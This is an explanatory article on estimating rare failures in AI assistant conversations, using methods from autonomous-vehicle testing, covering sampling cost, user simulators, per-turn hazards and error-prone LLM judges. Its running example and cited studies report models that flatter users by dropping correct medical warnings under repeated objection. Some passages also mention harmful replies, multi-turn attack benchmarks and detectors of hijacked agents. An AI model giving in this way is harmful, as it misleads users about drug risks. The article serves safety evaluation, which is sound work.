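# Estimating rare failures in AI conversations with methods from autonomous vehicle testing

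## Three tasks in vehicle testing, and why rare failures are hard to count

Safety validation means checking that a system behaves safely in the conditions where people will use it. Engineers who validate self-driving cars and aircraft collision-avoidance software do much of this work in simulation, because crashes on real roads endanger people and a mature system fails so rarely that waiting for failures takes too long. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha et al., 2018) cites an estimate that a self-driving car would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles on the road, and under some conditions hundreds of billions, to demonstrate its safety. Researchers have therefore developed methods for finding failures in simulation faster than random testing would, and others for estimating how probable those failures are.

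Developers of language models face a similar problem. An assistant may handle one kind of conversation correctly many thousands of times and then fail, and the developer wants to know how it fails and how often. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out that rare but severe failures become significant once a model has enough users, and that running the model and counting failures is a very inefficient way to measure them. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare outputs from language models. Hongseok Namkoong co-wrote both that paper and the 2018 vehicle study.

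### A pedestrian crossing and a drug interaction

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard parts of a validation problem. The system under test is the software whose failures the engineers are looking for. It operates in an environment, which a simulator imitates. Disturbances are random inputs from the environment. A safety property is a rule about what must never happen, and any violation of it is a failure.

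*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes a simple driving case. A car is 35 metres from a pedestrian crossing on a neighbourhood road, travelling at 11.2 metres per second, so at constant speed it would arrive in just over three seconds. A pedestrian 2 metres away is walking at 1 metre per second. The driving software is the system under test. The disturbances are the pedestrian's movement, which can be in any direction, and errors in the car's sensor readings. At each time step, the simulator applies new disturbances, lets the car respond, and moves the scene forward. The failure event is a collision.

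Whether the car hits the pedestrian depends on the whole sequence. A hesitation that is harmless at one moment may be fatal a second later if it coincides with a bad sensor reading. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, so the search space is very large. The methods also treat the driving software as a black box, which means that testers feed it inputs and record what it does without analysing its internals. Corso and colleagues explain that engineers can formally verify properties of small neural networks, but networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this. Language models are well into that range.

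The following sections use a conversation with a medical-information assistant as a running example. A user asks about taking two medicines together, and the assistant correctly warns that they interact. The user keeps objecting, and within ten turns (a turn is one user message and one reply) the assistant withdraws the warning.

In AI conversations, the system under test is the language model together with its instructions and any tools it can call, such as a drug database. The disturbances are the user's messages. The simulator is a program that produces those messages, sends them to the system and saves the transcript. A dialogue trajectory is the full sequence of user turns, model replies and tool results.

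The failure event needs an exact definition. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026), which tests medical models under pressure from users, counts only cases where the model's first, unpressured diagnosis is correct, and records a failure if the model departs from it at any later turn up to a fixed limit. Likewise, in the drug-interaction example, the assistant must first give the correct warning and then withdraw it in a later reply, up to the tenth. Returning to the warning afterwards does not cancel the failure, because the user may already have acted. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) found this kind of wavering in scripted five-turn medical conversations where the user argues for an unsafe belief. In 18.3% of them, the model held firm at first, agreed at the second turn, backed away at the third, and agreed again at the fourth and fifth.

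Failures of this type are common in conversations designed so that the user pressures the model. Across 20 model configurations, Joy and Farhan found that only 5.9% of conversations first went wrong at the opening question, while 53.2% first went wrong at the second turn, when the user appealed to personal experience. Even the most resistant model, GPT-5.4-Mini, agreed with the unsafe belief at least once in 50.3% of its conversations. A single challenge causes fewer failures. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) had a user dispute a correct medical answer once, and five open-weight models gave way in 6.99% of trials, with individual models ranging from 0.41% to 14.12%.

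None of these figures measures how often the failure occurs in ordinary use, where most people do not argue with the answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 100 conversations with the medical assistant leads to a drug-interaction warning, that one in 100 users who receive a warning keeps objecting, and that the assistant gives in to one in ten of those users. The failure would then occur in one conversation in 100,000, so a failure that is easy to provoke can still be rare in the assistant's overall traffic.

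| Concept | Pedestrian crossing | Medical assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | Driving software | Language model with its instructions and tools |
| Disturbance | Pedestrian's movement, sensor noise | User's message |
| Probability of disturbances | Model of traffic and sensor behaviour | User model: the assumed distribution of what users write |
| Step | Fraction of a second | One turn |
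| Simulator | Program that moves the car and the pedestrian | Program that produces user messages and keeps the transcript |
| Failure event | Collision | Withdrawal of a correct warning within ten turns |
| Failure check | Positions of car and pedestrian | Judge: a person, program or model that reads the transcript |
| Closeness to failure | Distance between car and pedestrian | Judge's score for how far a reply weakens the warning |

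Testing conversations differs from testing vehicles in two ways. First, a simulator can compute a collision from positions, but a person or a program has to read a transcript and decide whether the assistant withdrew its warning, and that decision can be wrong. Second, Corso and colleagues assume a fixed system and a fixed environment, so that the disturbances alone determine what happens. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same ten user messages can produce a failure in one run and none in the next.

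### The three tasks

Corso and colleagues distinguish three things an engineer might want from a simulator. Here, x is a sequence of disturbances and p(x) is its probability in the real environment.

Falsification is the search for any x that makes the system fail. It returns a concrete failure, which for the assistant means a transcript that a developer can read, replay and try to fix. It doesn't show how often similar failures would happen, because the search can produce messages that no patient would ever write, and a transcript doesn't show how many ordinary conversations would have gone well. Yang and colleagues distinguish their own work from red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to expose its faults, on the same basis, as does *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Stanford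 AI Lab's *black box safety validation*, a summary of the survey for a wider audience, lists as an open problem how confident an engineer can be in a system after such a search.

Most likely failure analysis looks for the sequence with the highest p(x) among all those that end in failure. At the crossing, this would be the collision that requires the least unusual combination of walking and sensor noise. This failure is more useful for setting priorities than an arbitrary one because it might plausibly happen. Koren and colleagues add that its likelihood is an upper bound on that of every other failure.

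The bound applies to each failing trajectory separately and does not limit their total probability. For text, that total can be far larger than the probability of any single trajectory. Yang and colleagues calculate that GPT-2 Small, an early language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), can produce about 10⁴⁷ different sequences of just ten tokens. A ten-turn conversation may run to thousands of tokens, so any exact wording has a minute probability. If the most likely failing conversation had probability 10⁻³⁰⁰, and 10²⁹⁵ other failing conversations were about as likely, the assistant would still fail about once in 100,000 conversations.

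Failure probability estimation measures the total probability of failure across all trajectories. Formally, this is the expected value of an indicator that equals 1 when a trajectory drawn from the distribution p is a failure and 0 when it is not. A developer can compare this probability with a tolerable limit, or compare two versions of the assistant. The measure suits systems that nobody can make perfect. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that other drivers can cause a crash however a vehicle drives, so it is unreasonable to demand safety in every possible scenario and more sensible to measure the probability of an accident in normal traffic.

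A failure rate alone does little to help a developer fix the failures. Two assistants could have the same failure rate of one in 100,000, one because it defers to users who claim to be doctors and the other because it loses track of long conversations. The rate also holds only for the distribution of conversations it was estimated for. When Joy and Farhan shuffled the order of the four turns in which the user applies pressure, keeping the kinds of pressure the same, the share of GPT-5.4-Mini's conversations with at least one unsafe agreement fell from 50.3% to 42.3%.

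### The cost of direct sampling

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is direct sampling, also called naive Monte Carlo: draw N trajectories independently from the distribution of interest, count the failures, and divide by N. Call the true failure probability m. Each trajectory then contributes 1 with probability m and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of m(1 − m). Averaging N independent trajectories divides the variance by N, so the standard deviation of the estimate is

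√( m(1 − m) / N ).

For rare events the absolute size of this error is a poor guide. An error of 0.001 is negligible if m is 0.5 and useless if m is 0.00001. Relative error, the standard deviation divided by the true value, is more informative:

e = √( (1 − m) / (N m) ).

Solving for N gives the number of trajectories that a chosen relative error requires:

N = (1 − m) / (m e²).

O'Kelly and colleagues reach the same result for vehicles. They state it as roughly 1/(m e²), because 1 − m is almost exactly 1 for a rare event. With m = 0.00001 and a relative error e of 10%, N is about 10 million conversations. At ten turns each, the assistant has to write 100 million replies.

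Multiplying N by m gives the expected number of failures in the sample, which is about 1/e² whatever the value of m. A relative error of 10% takes about 100 observed failures, and 5% takes about 400. In the example, collecting 100 failures means also simulating 9,999,900 conversations without one. If each simulated conversation cost one cent, an assumed price, the estimate would cost $100,000 for one failure event and one version of the model. For an event with probability 10⁻⁹, the rarest that Yang and colleagues study, the same precision would take 100 billion conversations and a billion dollars.

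Smaller samples do worse than the word "imprecise" suggests. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 conversations, which is a large test by most standards, while the true rate is one in 100,000. There is a 90% chance that the sample contains no failures at all, giving an estimate of zero. If a failure does turn up, the estimate is at least one in 10,000, ten times too high. No outcome of the test comes close to the right answer. With 100,000 conversations the developer expects one failure, and still has a 37% chance of seeing none. (A run without failures can support an upper confidence bound on the rate, which is a different kind of statement from an estimate.)

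In the medical example, a developer who knew how often users receive a warning and keep objecting could simulate only those users. The assistant gives in to one in ten of them, so the formula would require 900 conversations instead of 10 million. But any error in the assumed share of such users would cause a proportional error in the final figure, which would also leave out failures that arise in other ways, such as when a polite user asks one confusing follow-up question.

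### One in 100,000 at the scale of deployment

A failure rate of 0.00001 can be too high for a system with heavy traffic. At the start of 2026, more than 40 million people a day used ChatGPT for health information, according to OpenAI figures in Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). By July, OpenAI put the number at more than 300 million people a week, according to *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家.

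Those figures are numbers of people, but the formula needs numbers of conversations. Two studies allow a rough cross-check. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* gives the daily message volume for mid-2025. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* found that one conversation in ten was mainly about health in a panel of US users who shared their chats with researchers. If an average conversation contains ten user messages, 2.5 billion messages a day would include about 25 million health conversations. That is the same order of magnitude as one conversation for each of OpenAI's 40 million daily users.

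At one failure per 100,000, a service of that size would wrongly withdraw between 250 and 400 drug-interaction warnings a day, or about 90,000 to 150,000 a year. Some of these failures would cause no harm because the user would ask a pharmacist or decide against the second medicine. Even so, few developers would knowingly accept that number, and a test of 10,000 conversations would probably have found no failures. In six to ten hours, the service would handle the 10 million conversations that direct sampling requires, but its operator would have to judge them to learn the failure rate.

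## Defining the probability: users, model sampling and conversation length

Two of the three invented numbers behind the rate of one in 100,000 describe the users, and the third describes the assistant. The failure probability is therefore defined only for a particular distribution of conversations, which a tester specifies by stating what users write, how the model samples its words and how long conversations last.

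### The probability of a dialogue trajectory

Call the user's messages u₁, u₂ and so on, and the model's replies a₁, a₂ and so on. The probability of a conversation of n turns is a product:

p(trajectory) = p_user(u₁) × p_model(a₁ | u₁) × p_user(u₂ | u₁, a₁) × … × p_model(aₙ | everything before it) × p_user(leaves | everything before)

The vertical bar means "given". After the first message, each turn adds one factor for the reply and one for what the user does next, which may be to leave. If the assistant calls a tool whose results vary, such as a web search, each result adds a factor too. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same structure for extending its single-question method to conversations.

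Direct sampling only requires drawing each message in order. Other methods also need the numerical values of some factors. An outside tester, who can send messages to the model but cannot see its weights, can compute only some of these values.

| Factor | Can an outside tester draw from it? | Can an outside tester compute it? |
|---|---|---|
| First message | Yes, from a log or a user model | Only for a user model with known probabilities |
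| Model's reply | Yes, by sending the conversation so far | Only if the provider returns the probability of each token |
| User's next message, or leaving | Yes, from a user model | Only for a user model with known probabilities; never for real users |

The reply factor is harder to compute for models that reason before they answer. Many chains of reasoning can lead to the same visible reply, so the reply's probability is the sum over all of them. Angell and colleagues avoid the sum by treating the reasoning and the answer as one output, but that requires access to the reasoning.

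### Three probabilities that studies call risk

Angell and colleagues hold the user's message fixed and measure how often the model's randomly sampled replies are harmful. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models and sampled 10,000 replies to each request. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them.

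This kind of probability applies only to one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply was 5 × 10⁻¹² with the original wording and 1.5 × 10⁻³ with the worst rewording, about 300 million times higher.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, do the reverse and put all the randomness in the inputs. Their models always choose the most probable token, so the same input always gives the same output. They specify the input distribution exactly, for example as a string of English words drawn independently of each other. A "failure" occurs when the model outputs a particular token. Because the distribution is explicit and the models are small, Wu and Hilton could run about 4.3 billion random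 inputs to establish the true probabilities, which lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

A deployed assistant receives different messages and can reply differently to the same message. Its joint failure probability is the failure probability for each message, averaged over the distribution of messages. Suppose two assistants each fail on one question in 1,000 on average. Assistant A always fails on one particular question in every 1,000 and never on the rest, while assistant B has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on any question. If a tester makes both always choose the most probable token, A's measured failure rate stays at one in 1,000, but B will probably show no failures. If the tester instead samples many replies to a single question, the measured rate is correct for B but either zero or 100% for A.

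Estimating the drug-interaction failure requires the joint probability, because the failure depends on both who objects and how the assistant happens to reply. Angell and colleagues did not estimate this kind of probability for ordinary use. They say a user model of everyday prompts would be an extremely valuable extension of their work.

### Four user models

This problem is easier for vehicle engineers. They can point a distance sensor at a target, record thousands of readings and fit a distribution to the errors, or take the error range from the manufacturer's specification. Pedestrians are less predictable than sensors, but a few numbers for position and speed describe their movement, and cameras can record it. A user's message can be any text of any length, and it depends on what the assistant has just written. People who test conversations have four main substitutes for a measured noise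 model, and each assigns high probability to different conversations.

If the users come from logged conversations, the probability of a message depends on what people wrote to one service during one period. Many researchers use WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The messages in logs are real, but few logged conversations are useful for studying long ones. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) kept 199,249 of about 3.2 million WildChat conversations after filtering out those with only one user message, among others. A log of 200,000 conversations with the medical assistant would contain about 20 users who keep objecting and two failures. The logged users were also replying to an older assistant, so if the assistant under test answers differently, the next logged message may no longer make sense.

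A language model playing the user can respond to any reply. Researchers usually instruct an ordinary assistant model to play this role, which makes clear, complete and cooperative messages likely. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model, UserLM-8b, on 343,951 WildChat conversations to predict what the user would write next, including when the user would leave. Its messages are therefore likely to resemble those in WildChat.

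*How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) models the user as moving at random between questions of similar meaning on a graph of related queries. The tester chooses all the probabilities and so knows them exactly, but they don't describe any particular group of users.

Some stress testing uses the probability that the tested model assigns to a user's message as a measure of how plausible the message is, which requires no separate user model. Measurements by Naous and colleagues suggest that this probability is a poor measure. They computed perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, for real users' messages in a collection outside UserLM-8b's training data. Given a summary of what the user wanted, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4 and the assistant model Llama3-8B-Instruct had one of 36.3. The gap compounds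 with every token, so for a 50-token message at those averages, the assistant model's probability would be more than 10³⁴ times smaller than UserLM-8b's. A search guided by the assistant's likelihood may therefore rank an ordinary, badly typed objection below a polished one that few patients would write.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated users with people most directly. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulated users brought the same 165 airline and shopping tasks to the same customer-service agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% for people. When something went wrong, simulated users made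 fewer accusations than people and changed their approach more often. The people were paid to play customers, so real customers with money at stake might push back even harder.

This matters for the medical assistant because its failure depends on users who keep objecting. Naous and colleagues tested persistence by having an assistant say it was unsure and suggest a different topic. GPT-4o, playing the user, kept to its original question 71% of the time, compared with 95% for UserLM-8b. A tester who used GPT-4o as the patient would probably see too few repeated objections, and therefore too few withdrawn warnings.

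Changing only the model that simulates the customer can considerably change an agent's measured success rate, which ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026). Compared with people in the United States, simulated users made the agent look worse on the hardest tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so no single factor would correct the estimates. The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users and 24.5% of those with people. Most failures with people began with the user, for example through a misunderstanding.

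Training a model on real users' messages makes it better at simulating users, but researchers disagree about how much. In Naous and colleagues' coding and mathematics tasks, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o was also prompted to play the user, and 57.4% when the user was UserLM-8b, a model trained on real users' messages. They take the lower figure to be more realistic, although they did not run the tasks with people. Zhou and colleagues compared simulated users with people, and UserLM-8b scored 62.0 out of 100 on their index of similarity to human users, below several assistant models prompted to play the user. The agent succeeded less often with UserLM-8b than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulator's difficulty in following complex instructions, so a lower success rate does not necessarily mean that the simulated user is more realistic.

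In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared whole populations of real and simulated users. They had a language model describe how each user behaved, sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters, and measured how far the two populations' shares in those clusters diverged, with zero meaning identical. Two sets of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 on coding tasks and 0.020 on writing tasks. The closest of 24 simulators differed from real users by 0.246 on coding. On writing, the closest was UserLM-8b at 0.411, and its training data overlapped with the test conversations. A mix of two simulators with complementary habits was closer to real users than either one alone.

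Newer simulators are harder to tell from people. Gul and colleagues trained UserLM-2.0 against a classifier that they repeatedly retrained to recognise its output. In their October 2026 results, 71.8% of its conversations passed a naturalness test, compared with 10.2% for the best prompted assistant, GPT-5.6-Sol. The test is lenient, since a conversation passes if any of three detectors rates it at least as likely to be human as not. UserLM-2.0's pass rate was 46.2% when the simulated user also had to convey most of what it was supposed to ask for, end the conversation and avoid basic errors such as copying its instructions. In *ConvApparel* (2026), a study of product-recommendation assistants, a classifier that recognised about 99% of new human conversations gave near-zero human-likeness scores to every simulator tested.

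All these studies measure common behaviour, but a rare failure may depend on behaviour that they hardly sample. In the medical example, one conversation in 10,000 contains a warning followed by persistent objections. Mehri and colleagues used 5,000 real conversations for each type of task, and a sample of that size would contain on average 0.5 such conversations. A simulator could match real users on every published measure and still produce persistent objectors ten times too often or too rarely, and the estimated failure probability would then be wrong by the same factor.

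### Conversation length and the per-turn hazard

A longer conversation gives the assistant more chances to fail. Let T be the turn at which the first failure happens. The hazard at turn t is the chance of a first failure at that turn, given none before:

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

The chance of getting through n turns without a failure is the product of the chances of getting through each one, so the probability of at least one failure within n turns is

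F(n) = 1 − (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n)).

With a hazard of 1% at every turn, F is 9.6% after 10 turns, 18.2% after 20 and 39.5% after 50. A failure probability "per conversation" is therefore incomplete without a conversation length.

Real conversations end when users leave, so their lengths vary. If the hazard is small and the same at every turn, the failure probability is approximately the hazard multiplied by the average number of turns. Simulated conversations often have the wrong average length. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) reports that real WildChat conversations averaged 4.31 turns, while three kinds of prompted simulator without a length limit averaged between 6.45 and 8.62. At a hazard of 0.1% per turn, the real conversations would fail about 0.43% of the time and the longest simulated ones about 0.86%, even if every simulated message were realistic. An instruction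 limiting the length lowered one simulator's average to 4.45 turns.

Matching the average conversation length is not enough if the hazard changes from turn to turn. Satisfied users tend to leave early, so in real conversations a larger share of the users in later turns are still confused or unhappy. A simulator that ends conversations at random would include too few of these users in the later turns, where the assistant may be most likely to fail.

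Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, studied how the hazard develops under sustained pressure. They asked nine language models 700 exam-style questions from 39 subjects and kept only the conversations in which the model's first answer was correct. Up to eight scripted follow-ups then challenged the answer, for example by appealing to an expert, claiming that most people disagree, or using a rude tone. The event was the first incorrect answer, and conversations that stayed correct for all eight rounds counted as "censored", meaning that observation stopped before any failure occurred. The data covered 36,951 turns.

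Li and colleagues tested a warning system on 140 held-out conversations, of which 88 failed within eight rounds, at round 5.7 on average. A constant hazard of about 12% per round would produce the same number of failures, but at round 3.9 on average. The hazard must therefore have risen as the conversations went on. The rise could come from conversation length, but it could also come from the order of the objections. Joy and Farhan showed, by reshuffling medical conversations, that order affects how often a model gives in.

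Li and colleagues also measured how much the user's messages changed in meaning. A sharp change between consecutive messages went with a much higher hazard, about 4.7 times as high for GPT-4o per unit of change on their scale. The size of this effect varied over the conversation, but the standard Cox model multiplies the hazard by a factor that must stay constant. Models that predict the time to failure directly gave more accurate probabilities. A warning system built on one of them raised an alert before the failure in 76% of failing conversations and at least one alert in 19% of conversations that stayed correct.

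The paper's conclusion that gradual change protects the model is less secure. The paper adds up the changes over each conversation, and this total can only grow, so a conversation that lasts eight rounds will usually have a larger total than one that fails in the second. Some of the apparent protection may come from this difference in length. The paper also defines its high-risk group as the conversations with the most accumulated change and reports that half of them failed by about round four, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

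The scripted user in this study objects at every round and never leaves, whatever the model replies. The results therefore show how the model responds to one severe simulated user. To estimate the failure probability in ordinary use, a developer would also need to know how many users object, and how many times.

### One assistant, two user models

Suppose the medical assistant gives its warning in the first reply, leaving nine turns in which the user can object. The earlier example assumed that the assistant gives in to one in ten users who object in all nine. If the hazard is the same after each objection, it must be about 1.2%, because nine chances of 1.2% give a total probability of about 10%.

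Two hypothetical user models both lead to a warning in one conversation in 100. In the "persistent minority" model, one warned user in 100 objects at every turn and the rest accept the warning at once. In the "brief doubt" model, every warned user has a 30% chance of objecting after each reply and otherwise leaves. Many users in the "brief doubt" model object once or twice, but almost none would object nine times.

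| | Persistent minority | Brief doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Warned users who object at least once | 1% | 30% |
| Warned users who would object nine times | 1% | 0.002% |
| Failure probability if the hazard is equal after every objection | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Failure probability if the assistant never gives in before the fifth objection | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1.4 million |

If the hazard is equal, brief doubt causes five times as many failures, because users who doubt briefly raise about five times as many objections in total. With the ChatGPT traffic estimated earlier, that would mean 1,250 to 2,000 wrongly withdrawn warnings a day instead of 250 to 400.

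In the last row, the assistant still fails in one in ten conversations with persistent users, but all the risk comes at the fifth objection or later. The persistent minority still causes one failure in 100,000 conversations. Users with brief doubts now cause about one-fourteenth as many, because most of them leave before the assistant is likely to give in. A developer who tested the assistant only against users who object nine times, and recorded only whether it gave in, could not tell which of the two rows applied.

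## Judging conversations when real failures are rare

The estimates so far assume that we know which conversations failed. People cannot read the 10 million transcripts that direct sampling needs, so testers usually have another language model judge them. When failures are rare, that model's mistakes can easily outnumber the real failures.

### A thousand false alarms for ten failures

Two numbers describe a judge that answers yes or no. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of real failures that it flags. Its false positive rate, f, is the share of conversations without a failure that it flags anyway. If the true failure probability is m, the judge flags this share of all conversations:

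q = s × m + f × (1 − m)

At the rate in the running example, one million conversations contain 10 real failures. A judge that catches all 10 but has a false positive rate of 0.1% also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 conversations without failures. The raw estimate is then about 1,010 failures per million, roughly 100 times too high. Accuracy is a useless measure here because this judge classifies about 99.9% of conversations correctly, while a judge that never flagged anything would classify 99.999% correctly.

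Sensitivity matters much less than the false alarm rate. Missing half of the failures would lower the count by five, while the false alarms raise it by 1,000. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same asymmetry in a system that Pinterest runs daily. Missed violations can lower an estimate no further than zero, but the relative error from false alarms is roughly f/m, which has no upper limit.

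Benchmarks for judges tend to hide this because failures are common in them. In *RankJudge* (2026), the judge compares two conversations, exactly one of which contains a flawed reply. For *DailySafe* (2026), researchers manually checked Claude Opus 5.5's safety verdicts on 300 multi-turn interactions and agreed with 269. That is a reasonable result for comparing models that fail often. But an error rate of 10% is about 10,000 times the failure rate in the medical example, and 300 conversations are too few to distinguish a false positive rate of 0.1% from zero.

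Some judges wrongly flag harmless conversations far more often. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 judge configurations on conversations between people and AI companions. Their false positive rates ranged from 3% to 90%, with a median of 26%. Even the lowest rate would produce 30,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations.

The rate also depends on which harmless conversations the judge reads. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports on a detector that flagged 11.8% of ordinary trajectories but 38.7% of "hard negatives", which are harmless but difficult to tell from attacks. When 2% of trajectories were attacks, the detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. For the medical assistant, hard negatives would be conversations in which the user objects nine times and the assistant keeps its warning.

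A tester can reduce false alarms by giving the judge fewer conversations. Only 10,000 of the million contain a drug-interaction warning. If a simple program could reliably pick these out, a judge with a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise 10 false alarms instead of 1,000, though the estimate would still be twice the true value.

### Judges' errors in long conversations

A withdrawn warning is hard to spot from one reply, which may look harmless until the judge compares it with the earlier warning. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, found many defects that are hard to spot for the same reason in an ordering agent that their startup runs for a coffee brand, such as a cart containing items the customer never requested. The automatic quality gate reported no failures in 100 simulated conversations, mostly of five to nine user turns, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

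The judge model had flagged many of the problems. It noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes described errors in the cart or the order confirmation. The scoring form had no category for such errors, and the gate reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks. The study is therefore better evidence about a badly connected pipeline than about how well language models read transcripts.

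Different judges can also give very different failure rates for the same system. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, two newer judges differed by about 30% in the success rates they measured against two of the models. But disagreement between judges does not always change the failure count. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues had three leading models score 112 replies from 15 adversarial conversations on a five-point scale. Pairs of judges gave the same score only 41% to 60% of the time, but they disagreed mainly about whether a refusal was "hard" or "soft". All three agreed on the four replies counted as failures.

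Some flags look like false alarms because the judge defines failure more broadly than the study does. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people re-read 25 answers that a judge had flagged even though they avoided a false claim the researchers had planted. None was a false alarm, and in 22 the judge had flagged a different, real error. A judge that looks for "unsafe medical advice" would likewise flag wrong doses as well as withdrawn warnings. The wrong-dose flags would be correct, but counting them would inflate the estimate for withdrawn warnings.

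### Correcting for known error rates

If the tester knows s and f, the formula for q can be solved for the true failure probability:

m = (q − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges. They estimate s and f from human-labelled examples and give a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both. In one case they present, about 200 labelled examples are enough for an interval 10 percentage points wide. An interval that wide would be useful for a benchmark score but not for a rate of one in 100,000.

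If the error rates are known exactly, the correction recovers the 10 failures per million from the 1,010 flags, but a small error in f ruins the estimate. The table shows the effect of assuming that f is 0.1% when its true value is slightly different.

| Actual false positive rate | Flags in a million conversations | Corrected number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 910 | −90 |
| 0.10% | 1,010 | 10 |
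| 0.11% | 1,110 | 110 |

Even if f were known exactly, a sample of this size would be too small to give a reliable estimate. The number of false alarms varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about √1,000, or 32, which is three times the number of real failures. The corrected estimate would be negative more than a third of the time.

The labelling cost follows from the same reasoning. If people check K conversations without failures to measure f, the standard error of f is about √(f/K). Keeping this below a fraction e of the true failure probability requires

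K = f / (m² e²).

With a false positive rate f of 0.001, a failure rate m of 0.00001 and a relative error e of 10%, the correction needs K = 1 billion human labels. If people judged every conversation themselves, without error, they would need to label only 10 million for the same precision. In general, the correction needs f/m times as many human labels as having people judge every conversation, so it saves work only if the false positive rate is below the failure rate.

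Negative estimates also occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to systems that recommend products and films. On the film catalogue, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The correction also fails when a judge flags nothing, as with the ordering agent, because with q = 0 it can only return zero or a negative number, however many defects there are.

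*Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests whether a system stays under a chosen failure limit. It uses the judge's measured error rates to convert that limit into a limit on the share of conversations flagged. For the judge in the example, a limit of one failure in 100,000 becomes a limit of 0.101% on flags, compared with the 0.100% it would flag for an assistant that never failed.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the share of failures changes, provided that the judge's error rates for failures and for non-failures stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that these rates can differ greatly between the models being judged. Fiedler measures a judge's quality as s − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology exam questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09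 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. If testers corrected both models' results using the judge's error rates on just one of them, they could conclude with high confidence that the worse model is better. A developer comparing two versions of the medical assistant would therefore need separate labels for each.

### Sending the flags to people

In two-stage judging, the automatic judge checks every conversation, then people read all the flagged ones and a random sample of the rest. In the example, people would read the 1,010 flagged conversations and find the 10 real failures. False alarms then add reading time but no longer distort the estimate.

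The number of failures the judge missed remains uncertain. If people also read 3,000 unflagged conversations and find no failures, a common approximation called the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at 3 divided by the sample size, here 0.1%. The million conversations could therefore still contain about 1,000 missed failures, compared with the 10 found. Lowering that bound to 10 missed failures would require reading about 300,000 conversations. If the sample did contain one missed failure, that transcript would represent about 333 in the million and raise the estimated total from 10 to more than 340. Importance weights can magnify a single misjudged trajectory in the same way. Reading a random sample can therefore uncover a common type of failure that the judge overlooks, but it cannot show that the judge catches most of the rare failures.

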